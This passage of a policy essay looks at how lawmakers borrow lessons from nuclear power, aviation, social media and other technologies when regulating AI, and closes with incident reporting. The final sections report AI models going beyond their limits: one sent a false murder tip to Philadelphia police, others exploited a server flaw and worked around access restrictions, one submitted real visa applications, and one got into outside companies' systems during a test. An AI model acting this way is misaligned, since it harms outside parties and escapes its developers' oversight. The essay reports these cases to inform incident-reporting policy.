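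The physicist Bernard Cohen made the best-known case that regulators were responsible, calculating in 1990 that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of an American plant after adjusting for inflation. During the 1970s, the rules increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. The larger expense came from changing the rules during construction, when builders had to tear out finished work and pay interest while they waited. A hypothetical company that had borrowed $5 billion at 8% would owe another $400 million in interest for each year an almost finished reactor stood idle.

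In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT broke down the costs of American plants and found that "soft" expenses, such as engineering and supervising labour, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but only partly because of safety rules; low productivity on building sites was another large cause. Regulation could also have caused some of the soft costs, because new rules create work for engineers and supervisors. The study therefore narrows Cohen's claim without refuting it.

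Other evidence also points to several causes. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after 1973, and many of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island. The Vogtle reactors went through a streamlined licensing process that Congress had designed to prevent late changes, but they still cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that costs had risen far less in most other countries than in the United States, even though all these countries regulated reactors. Costs had fallen in South Korea, which repeatedly built the same few designs. Most likely, unstable rules made already difficult construction much more expensive.

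In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactor applications within eighteen months and to reconsider its radiation standards. This shows that his administration believed nuclear regulation had gone too far a year before it rejected licences for AI, so it could have applied a lesson from nuclear power. But its advisers cited the FDA and the speed of competition when they objected to licensing AI, and they did not need the example of reactors to reach that position. It is clearer that Andreessen used the nuclear example to support a view he already held, since he invests in AI companies and had long objected to regulating technology in general, though he may still be right about nuclear power.

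The cost argument applies only partly to AI. Checking a model does not require construction work to be redone. The June draft would have given the federal evaluator $100 million a year, which is no more than the training budget of the smallest developer that ARI's plan would cover. Delay could matter more, as it would under an FDA for AI, because a model loses much of its commercial value when a rival releases a better one.

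Cohen's complaint about rules that change halfway through a project applies more directly to AI. A developer can plan for a demanding test if it knows the test before training begins, but since June 2026 developers in the United States have faced criteria that officials have not published. By rejecting a formal licence, the administration has left companies with the kind of uncertainty that Cohen blamed for the cost of reactors.

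## Why do people draw opposite lessons from the same history?

Supporters of AI licensing point to nuclear regulators who can close a dangerous plant, while opponents point to the reactors that American companies never finished. When people look back at the early internet, some think of the companies that grew under light rules, and others think of the users harmed by those companies' products. Symbolic learning, in which people use history to defend a position they already hold, explains part of this disagreement. But people with no position to defend can also draw opposite conclusions from the same past, and psychologists and political scientists have identified several reasons why.

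### Which case comes to mind

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In one experiment, only 8% of the 50 students who tried the puzzle without help thought of this.

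Another 47 students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. With this story in front of them and a hint to use it, 76% of them solved the medical puzzle.

A later experiment showed how much the hint mattered. Students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they were told was a memory test, then tried the puzzle. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of those three had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the story equally well. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*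 and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

Two legislators can know the same history and still draw different lessons from it because different parts of it occur to them. Legislators also get many hints about which parts are relevant, usually from lobbyists and campaigners who already have an answer in mind.

However, students who read the fortress story proposed fewer other solutions, an average of 1.2 compared with 2.1 among those who had no story. Only 2% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those without a story. Students also transferred bad ideas. When they had to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 of 45 suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Of these 24, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading them out would not work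 because the rays would still affect tumour and healthy tissue equally.

Irrelevant details can also determine which past case comes to mind. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond when an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. Everyone read about the same crisis, but some versions contained reminders of the Second World War and others reminders of Vietnam. For example, refugees fled in railway boxcars or in small boats, and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall or in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who got the Second World War reminders recommended more forceful intervention than those who got the Vietnam reminders.

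Irrelevant comparisons also influenced experts. When Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included such a comparison with a current professional.

These effects may be weaker for real events that people already know something about. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) used two common explanations of the Second World War that suggest opposite lessons. Some participants read that the harsh Treaty of Versailles had helped to cause the war, while others read that appeasing Hitler at Munich had. Participants then read a made-up news article that described American policy towards Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and were asked to predict what Iran would do with its nuclear programme. Ghilani and colleagues expected participants to be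 more pessimistic when the American policy matched the mistake they had read about.

Across four such experiments, two of them about other conflicts, the average effect was only 0.08 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person whose lesson matched the news would be more pessimistic than one whose lesson did not about 52% of the time. Among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 57%. This is still small, but it suggests that analogies matter most when a technology is new and few people understand it.

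### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Officials deciding whether to go to war may not reason the way students do in a laboratory. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study how the United States decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Officials constantly cited history in public, but that is weak evidence that it shaped their decisions. Khong argues that they also relied on it in private to work out what kind of conflict they faced, what was at stake, and which options would succeed.

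American officials had learned from Munich that giving way to an aggressor leads to a bigger war. That explains why they wanted to fight in Vietnam but not how, since almost any use of force would have been consistent with that lesson. The Korean War explains more. In 1950 American troops saved South Korea from an invasion by the North, but when they advanced towards the Chinese border, China sent in a huge army. An official with Korea in mind would expect intervention to work but would also avoid provoking China. President Johnson's choices in 1965 fit both lessons. He bombed North Vietnam gradually and sent ground troops to the South, but rejected heavier bombing and an invasion of the North.

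This resembles the design test for regulatory lessons, because the Korean analogy explains a detail that a general wish to be tough does not. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Johnson also wanted to protect his domestic programme from the cost of a bigger war, and that alone might have led him to a middle option.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, and expected the Americans to fail too. In a long memo in October 1964, he listed ways Vietnam differed from Korea. The United Nations had backed the Korean intervention, South Korea had a stable government, and the enemy there had openly invaded across a border instead of supporting an insurgency. Most of his colleagues had settled on Korea as the right comparison, and reading his arguments did not persuade them otherwise.

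Citing history can also win leaders public support, whether or not it informed their decisions. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) presented 4,444 Americans with hypothetical foreign policy decisions. When the president justified a decision with a historical analogy, the share who thought it the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked about as well, while appeals to gut feeling were less effective.

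### Listing likenesses and differences

In 1973 the historian Ernest May concluded, as Blair and colleagues recount, that policymakers tend to take the first comparison that occurs to them without testing whether it fits. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later taught officials at Harvard a remedy, published in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before deciding, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They should then list the likenesses and differences for each comparison that comes to mind.

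One of their cases was the swine flu scare of 1976. A young army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had the vaccine that autumn, but the epidemic never came. The government stopped the programme in December, after some of those people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that can cause paralysis. A list in March might have looked like this:

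| 1918 and 1976: likenesses | 1918 and 1976: differences |
|---|---|
| Apparently related viruses | Worldwide spread in 1918; no known spread beyond Fort Dix in 1976 |
| Infection passing between soldiers | Millions of deaths in 1918; one at Fort Dix |
| Death of a young, healthy adult | No flu vaccine or antibiotics in 1918; both available in 1976 |

The list would have shown Ford that the frightening part of the comparison, the number of deaths, had the least support. He would still have had to decide what to do, since a pandemic might have been starting. Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would make officials change course, as Russell Alexander, a public health expert, had done at the time. Asking this might have led officials to make the vaccine and store it until the virus turned up somewhere else.

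We can easily judge Ford too harshly because we now know that the epidemic didn't come. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports experiments in which people judged how likely various outcomes of past events had been. Those who had heard how an event ended thought that ending had been more likely than others did, even when what they had heard was false. Hearing an ending also changed which facts they considered relevant.

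Hindsight can distort lessons for AI by making past regulation look too weak or too strict. People who know what happened to some teenagers on social media may think Congress should have foreseen it in the 1990s. People who know that no American reactor accident has caused mass deaths may think the safety rules were excessive, although the rules may be the reason there were so few accidents. In both cases, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

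### The same evidence and different beliefs

Under Bayes' rule, people who start from different beliefs can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. How sure they were at the start matters too, as Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, illustrates with three policymakers who are considering a tax cut. Here is a version with invented numbers. Policymaker A believes the cut would reduce revenue by 6%, and B that it would raise revenue by 6%. Both are confident, so they give their existing belief three times as much weight as the new evidence. C expects no effect but is unsure, and gives the two equal weight. Evidence from abroad then suggests that such cuts raise revenue by 4%. The new estimates are:

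- A: (3 × −6 + 4) ÷ 4 = −3.5%
- B: (3 × 6 + 4) ÷ 4 = 5.5%
- C: (0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2%

All three have learned, and A and B are closer together than before, but they still disagree about whether to cut taxes. A would need more than four and a half times as much evidence, all pointing the same way, to expect revenue to rise. Economists might eventually collect that much evidence on taxes, but the history of technology seldom provides it, because a country usually builds a nuclear industry or a social media industry from scratch only once.

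Gilardi's study compared governments in 18 rich countries that were considering cuts to unemployment benefits. Such cuts are risky for politicians. In a 1996 survey of 13 rich countries, only 22.5% of people on average wanted less spending on benefits. For every pair of countries, Gilardi examined whether what followed one country's cuts affected how likely the other was to copy them.

Right-wing governments were more likely to copy a benefit cut when governments elsewhere had made cuts and won re-election, while left-wing governments were more likely to copy one when unemployment had fallen afterwards. A plausible explanation is that right-wing governments already believed lower benefits would get people back to work and were mainly unsure how voters would react, while left-wing governments doubted the policy itself and needed evidence that it worked. Gilardi could not measure these beliefs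 and had to assume that they followed ideology, so the governments' reasoning remains partly uncertain.

The same split between instrumental and political learning can occur with AI. One legislator may ask whether a social media law made children safer, while another asks whether its sponsors kept their seats. If the law was popular but didn't make children safer, the two could draw opposite lessons from it even though both have the facts right.

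No amount of evidence would settle some disagreements. Gilardi describes a model by Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter in which policymakers care about both a policy's effects and whether it fits their principles. Some opponents of the death penalty would still oppose it even if it reduced crime. Similarly, someone who thinks the state should never decide what software people may publish will reject AI licensing even if licences worked well for reactors.

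### Several lessons from one event

People can also draw different lessons from a single event by focusing on different parts of it. Schwarz-Plaschg (2018), in *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies*, found this in debates about nanotechnology. European policymakers and members of the public in discussion groups agreed that public opposition had kept GM food out of much of Europe. The policymakers saw the dispute over GM crops as a failure that they should not repeat. Members of the public tended to see it as a success, because ordinary people had stopped a product that powerful companies and governments wanted to sell them.

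One Austrian discussion group on nanotechnology in food made eleven comparisons with earlier technologies and products. It used five comparisons with GM food to make five different points, such as that only producers would benefit or that labels would put shoppers off.

At a public debate in Vienna in 2012, a student cited thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, as a warning that people might discover the dangers of nanotechnology twenty years too late. A politician called it "a great example" because governments had learned so much from it and improved their licensing systems. They drew different lessons because the student focused on the disaster and the politician on the response to it. Neither was wrong about thalidomide, but the politician's point was relevant only if the improved systems covered nanotechnology.

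Schwarz-Plaschg argues that analogies both open up and restrict what people think about. Comparing carbon nanotubes to asbestos fibres gave scientists a specific danger to investigate before anyone had fallen ill, and helped them win funding to do so. It also turned the debate towards questions that toxicologists could answer and away from who would benefit from the technology. Similarly, the students who read about the fortress stopped thinking of other cures.

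She adds that an analogy's success depends partly on who proposes it and on whether the audience already knows the story. This favours famous cases over more closely comparable ones. A senator can mention Facebook without explaining it, but would need several minutes to explain why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

### What people compare AI to

People have an unusually large number of comparisons to choose from when they discuss AI. Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what they use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) or its side effects (a pollutant). In his account, such comparisons can influence what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems reach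 legislators, how legislators frame those problems, and how judges apply the resulting law.

Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime in a city and then recommended what to do. Those who read that crime was a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read that it was a "virus" were more interested in measures like those used in public health. Maas does not claim that a metaphor determines the outcome, and even in the "virus" group a majority still favoured law and order.

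His review is a catalogue, so it cannot show how often legislators or companies use each comparison. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *From tools to thieves* (2025), asked Americans to describe AI in their own metaphors. They gathered more than 12,000 over twelve months and found that people increasingly described AI as warm and human-like, according to Making Science Public's overview of recent research, *Metaphors for AI* (2025). The overview also mentions work that found bland metaphors, such as a journey or a tool, in the language of the EU's AI Act. None of this research measures whether members of Congress cite social media more often than nuclear power, or whether those who do so vote differently. Without such figures, quotations in newspapers are a poor guide to which history legislators rely on most.

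### Judging a convenient analogy

People who distrust an analogy often attack the person who made it. An investor who cites nuclear power to argue against AI rules stands to make money, and a campaigner who cites social media may have wanted strict rules all along. Such motives are evidence of why people chose an analogy, but the analogy can still be correct. The investor's motive, for example, is hardly any evidence about how regulation affected reactors.

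An analogy used as an argument can be wrong, because it depends on claims that can be false. Maas's view that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose, is reasonable for a loose image, such as AI as an alien. One can test an argument by analogy by writing out its claims that a certain policy had a certain effect in the earlier case, that it did so for a certain reason, and that the same reason applies now. Each claim can then be checked without knowing who proposed it.

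In an example from Maas's review, artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the artists' work. Critics of that comparison likened the programs instead to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps only the measurements. The artists wanted to be paid and the companies wanted not to pay, so motives cannot settle which comparison is right. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to recover training images from the generator Stable Diffusion, concentrating on 350,000 that appeared many times in its training data. They recovered about a hundred near-copies. The collage comparison therefore seems wrong for the great majority of pictures, though the inspector comparison seems wrong for a few. A court would still have to decide whether taking the measurements was legal, because no analogy can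 prove that.

When people have a stake in the lesson they draw from history, their description of the earlier case deserves as much scrutiny as their comparison with the present. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes supporters of later American wars who rewrote the history of Vietnam as a war the United States could have won, to show the value of "staying the course".

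Motives also affect which cases people hear about. Suppose early regulation helped in eight out of ten earlier industries and did harm in two. An opponent of regulation could describe those two accurately and still leave an audience with the wrong impression. The audience would need to hear about the other eight to correct it, since the two failures are real and calling the speaker biased would not change that.

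Looking at several cases can also help legislators ask more precise questions. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe earlier research suggesting that people who compare several examples can form a general rule, which they may apply to a new problem more successfully than any single example. A legislator who knows only about social media has to ask whether AI is like social media, which is too vague to answer. One who has also looked at drugs, reactors and aircraft can ask under what conditions companies report their own failures honestly, and whether those conditions apply to AI companies.

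## Under what conditions does a lesson transfer?

Anyone who compares AI with earlier technologies needs to know which features to compare. Political scientists have worked for more than thirty years on the similar problem of how to tell whether a programme that works in one country will work in another. Much of their advice applies to technologies too.

Rose gave his fullest answer in a 1993 book. He expected a programme to transfer more easily when little about it is unique, different kinds of organisation could run it, and the borrower has comparable money and staff. He thought it also helped if the link between cause and effect is simple, the change is small, the two governments already depend on each other, and the borrower shares the values behind the programme. By these standards, a break reminder for chatbot users is easy to borrow and an international inspectorate is very hard, but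 the standards don't measure whether either would work.

He later added practical obstacles. A government may have no room for another programme among its existing commitments, or no resources to run it. Officials may also misunderstand what the programme requires, because it grew out of beliefs and habits they don't share. The risk of misunderstanding is considerable when software companies borrow from reactor engineers.

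Rose also warns developing countries against copying what rich countries do now, and suggests they look at what those countries did while they were becoming rich. The same advice suits a young industry. Modern aviation rules are based on a century of accident records. AI regulators have no comparable records, so they may learn more from the early decades of flight than from current aviation practice.

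In 2000, David Dolowitz and David Marsh identified three reasons borrowed policies fail. In an uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its original setting. In an incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out something that made the policy succeed. In an inappropriate transfer, the borrower ignores economic, social or political differences between the two places. Their example was Britain's Child Support Agency, which opened in 1993 and took ideas from American states, particularly Wisconsin. The agency became notorious for wrong assessments and uncollected payments, and in 2006 the government decided to replace it.

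Transfers between technologies can also be uninformed, incomplete or inappropriate. Officials seem to have been uninformed when they adopted case-by-case risk assessment for GM crops, since they kept a fault that experience with nuclear power had already exposed. The Asilomar AI Principles were an incomplete transfer because their organisers left out the grant conditions that had given the biologists' recommendations force. CE marking may prove inappropriate for hiring software, but nobody can know until the EU's high-risk rules apply.

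These labels are much easier to apply after a failure than before one. Every borrowed policy leaves something out, and people tend to call the omission crucial only if the policy then goes badly. Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, question whether lesson-drawing and policy transfer differ from ordinary policymaking at all. Finding out how others handled a problem before choosing a solution is part of an official's job. A list of conditions is therefore useful only if legislators can check them in advance.

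Even a sound lesson may never become law. *Types of learning and varieties of innovation* (Goyal and Howlett, 2024) connects learning to the multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon devised to explain why the US government takes up some issues and not others. In this framework, three things happen more or less separately: people come to see something as a problem, experts refine possible solutions, and the political mood changes. Policy changes when a deadline or a shocking event opens a "window of opportunity" and a determined advocate uses it to bring the problem, the solution and the politics together. Goyal and Howlett conclude that learning is likely to produce a new policy only if it contributes to that moment.

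This conclusion comes from theory and was not tested against cases, and a window of opportunity is suspiciously easy to find once a law has passed. But it fits the history of American chemicals law. Democrats understood the law's faults by 2009, yet Congress did not reform it until 2016, when chemical companies wanted reform too.

### Matching AI to a precedent

Some researchers have tried to work out which precedent suits which kind of AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by the resources they require, their security risks, how far people agree about those risks, and whether they involve physical assets that governments can control.

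In Vermeer's scheme, an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. A model like the internet's may suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is widely accessible but may still be very dangerous, Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as a possible model and advises caution about the precedent of encryption. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but anyone could copy the software, and the government lifted most of the restrictions around 2000.

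This is more useful than asking what AI as a whole is like, because it ties each precedent to features that a regulator can observe. But one model can move between categories. A powerful model kept on a company's own servers resembles Vermeer's nuclear case. If somebody steals or publishes the weights, the model becomes accessible within hours and is still dangerous, so the regulator would immediately need different rules. The same model may also be harmless for nearly all its users and dangerous for a few.

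Ulnicane and colleagues complained instead that people writing AI policy had hardly used the experience of earlier technologies. They analysed 49 policy documents that governments, international organisations, consultancies and other groups in Europe and the United States published between 2016 and 2018. Some of the documents that mentioned history used it selectively. One from the consultancy Accenture cited the internet as evidence that a foundational technology "can serve everyone", but did not discuss surveillance or people without access.

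They also noticed that the people who wrote these documents often warned that regulation might be premature because AI was uncertain and hard to define. The writers rarely raised those objections to ethics codes, even though the difficulty of defining AI makes a code just as hard to write. This suggests that many of the writers were looking for reasons not to regulate, rather than weighing what had worked before.

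The complaint that AI debates neglect history is now dated, as Maas's 55 analogies and the 43 works in Hatz's review indicate. The six lessons that Ulnicane and colleagues propose also would not have helped much with the details of a law, such as when a company should have to report an accident. The lessons include involving more people in decisions, putting the benefits to society first, and drawing on "Responsible Innovation", an approach in which researchers try to anticipate the effects of their work and consult the public.

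### Five conditions

The research on transfer and the history of these technologies together suggest five conditions:

- **Cause:** somebody knows why the old tool worked or failed.
- **Feature:** whatever made the tool work, or fail, is also present in the new technology.
- **Carrier:** people, an agency, a statute or a technical standard can bring the lesson across.
- **Backing:** a group with enough power to get its way gains from applying the lesson.
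- **Timing:** a decision is open when the lesson arrives.

The table compares them with the verdicts on ten earlier cases. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Case | Verdict | Cause | Feature | Carrier | Backing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review, from nuclear power and chemicals to GM crops | Inheritance | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early public consultation, from GM crops to nanotechnology in Britain | Real learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
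| Reform of US chemicals law, 2009–10 | Blocked lesson | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Central enforcement, from the GDPR to the Digital Services Act | Real learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties, from platforms to AI models | Inheritance | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing Section 230 protection from generative AI | Blocked lesson | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
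| Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Real learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| AI Safety Levels, from biosafety | Emulation | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety cases, from nuclear power and other industries to AI | Real learning | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separating promotion from regulation, from nuclear power to AI | No carry-over | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

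In the table, the cause of the earlier outcome was known in cases of real learning but not in cases of inheritance or emulation. The table can't be evidence for this link, because the link follows mostly from the definitions. A policy counts as inherited or emulated when nobody assessed how the original performed.

The lesson that promotion and regulation should be separate is more informative. Americans know why the Atomic Energy Commission failed, the Commerce Department has a similar conflict of interest, and Congress is considering where to put an AI regulator. But a correct and relevant lesson can still go unused when, as here, nobody prominent argues for it and no powerful group would gain from it.

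Two cases fit these conditions badly. Safety cases worked in nuclear power partly because an outside regulator could reject them, yet they have spread to AI, where there is usually no such regulator. This may mean that people can learn from part of a tool, or that the AI version will disappoint. In the second case, the Senate voted against the moratorium even though many AI companies and Republican leaders wanted it and had plenty of power. The states and child-safety campaigners who gained from its defeat turned out to have more power, but that would have been hard to predict. Almost any policy benefits somebody powerful, so powerful backing is of little use as a condition unless an investigator names the group before the vote.

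Ten cases can't establish five conditions. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. The cases also aren't independent. European officials worked on the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act in quick succession, and lessons from nuclear power were applied to GM crops, which in turn provided lessons for nanotechnology.

A condition can also match the outcomes by chance. Suppose there are only five independent cases, and a condition that has no influence on the outcome is present or absent at random, like a coin toss. It has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes. An author who considers twenty such conditions before choosing a list has a 47% chance of finding at least one that matches all five. The list is best used as a set of questions to ask before borrowing a policy.

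### Why pilots report their mistakes

Incident reporting is a good case for studying those questions because aviation and nuclear power have used it for decades and governments are now trying to set it up for AI.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA.

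The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the programme in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts remove the names, look for hazards and issue warnings. The reporter gets back a dated slip. If the FAA later discovers that the reporter broke a rule unintentionally, it waives the penalty as long as they reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

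Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident, and of listed incidents such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. The board has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. Its investigators collect the wreckage and the flight recorders, question witnesses, and publish their judgment of the probable cause. The board can't fine anyone or write rules, and nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives the people involved less reason to hide things from it.

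Nuclear regulators rely more on mandatory reporting. A reactor's operator must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of other listed events, such as an automatic emergency shutdown. A written report on the cause and the repairs follows within 60 days. Most of these events hurt nobody. The commission publishes the reports, and operators share further details privately through INPO, the industry body they founded after Three Mile Island. Like the TWA crash, that accident followed a similar event elsewhere, and nobody had passed on a warning. Nuclear power has no equivalent of the independent safety board, so the commission sometimes has to investigate events that its own decisions helped to cause.

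The move of voluntary reporting from the FAA to NASA gives an unusually clear idea of why it works, because the reports and the people making them stayed much the same and the main change was who received them. The number of crashes the reports have prevented is harder to show, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved in the same decades.

### What AI developers have to report

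Three laws require the developers of the most advanced AI models to report incidents.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Death or injury from theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
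| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days from when the developer becomes aware |

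California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. This resembles NASA's treatment of pilots' reports, but it is weak evidence that anyone copied aviation, because governments often protect confidential business information. The deadlines look more like those in cybersecurity law. The GDPR, for example, gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data after they become aware of it.

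All three laws focus on serious harm, so an AI developer often doesn't have to report a failure that hurt nobody, whereas a reactor operator must report even an emergency shutdown that worked as intended. None of the laws creates an investigator independent of both the company and the regulator.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen a person matching the description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including the police department's page for unsolved murders. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything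 destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, described this and other cases. Models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) recounts another case, in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to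 load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, but the department did not process any of them.

Anthropic called the police 81 days after the false tip. Nobody at the company knew about the tip for the first 72 days, and the company then took nine days to report it. Neither California's nor New York's law covers a false tip that injures nobody. If the laws had applied, California's deadline of 15 days from discovery would have allowed the nine-day delay, and New York's 72-hour limit would have cut it by about six days. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 72 days.

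In an earlier case that took even longer to come to light, an early version of another Claude model got into outside companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Anthropic did not find out until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search that uncovered it. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and used its own models to help examine them. The article points out that reporting duties begin "the moment a company knows", and that finding out is expensive.

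A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident also gives the developer little reason to search for one, because the deadline never starts if it finds nothing. Aviation avoids much of this problem because crashes are hard to miss and large aircraft must carry flight recorders. Nuclear reactor operators must test their safety equipment on a schedule. To apply the lesson to AI, regulators would therefore also need to require developers to keep records of what their models do and search them regularly.

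Such a duty would have drawbacks. The Next Web doubts that many other developers could search on Anthropic's scale, so smaller ones might be unable to meet a uniform requirement. Regulators could also receive far more reports than they could read. Pilots report only what they judge worrying enough to mention, but an automated search applies no such filter unless someone supplies one. A legislator might limit the duty to models that act on the open internet or run without their usual safeguards. This narrower duty would still have covered the cases from 2026.

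The incidents also show why developers would benefit from hearing about one another's failures. An outside partner built all the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached the open internet by mistake. The Next Web had earlier linked a single vendor to breaches at three AI laboratories. If the first laboratory to discover such a fault had to tell the others, they could check their own tests. Similarly, TWA could have warned its pilots if it had known about the United flight.

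### After the disclosure

The federal government reacted quickly. Officials from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, told developers to notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted this instruction, which was the task force's first action. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

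At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for laboratories to report incidents. The next day, Hoefer adds, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models. Congress had passed no law to back these measures, but they were firmer than the self-policing agreement that AI companies had signed in September, which President Trump called "morally binding".

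The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This resembles the FAA's waiver, but the FAA protects an individual who made an honest mistake and still expects the airline to meet its own duties. Protecting the company could reward a developer that reports promptly but does little to prevent the next incident. A policy closer to the FAA's would protect the engineer who reports a problem to an outside body.

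Judged by the five conditions, incident reporting is a promising but incomplete transfer from aviation to AI. The reasons for its success in aviation are fairly well known, and developers, like airlines, can repeat one another's mistakes. But a developer may not know what its model did, whereas a pilot usually knows when a flight went wrong. Agencies with experience of cyberattacks can apply the lesson to AI. Mandatory reporting also has some backing, since OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice when a model gets around security controls, and a company that already reports its failures gains if its rivals must do so too. The October disclosures created an opportunity to act.

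The federal response was mostly a reaction to what AI models had done, but experience from aviation could still improve its design. The most valuable feature to borrow would be an investigator who has access to a company's records but no power to punish, because in October the public learned about Claude's behaviour mainly from the company that had built it.

### Keeping a lesson

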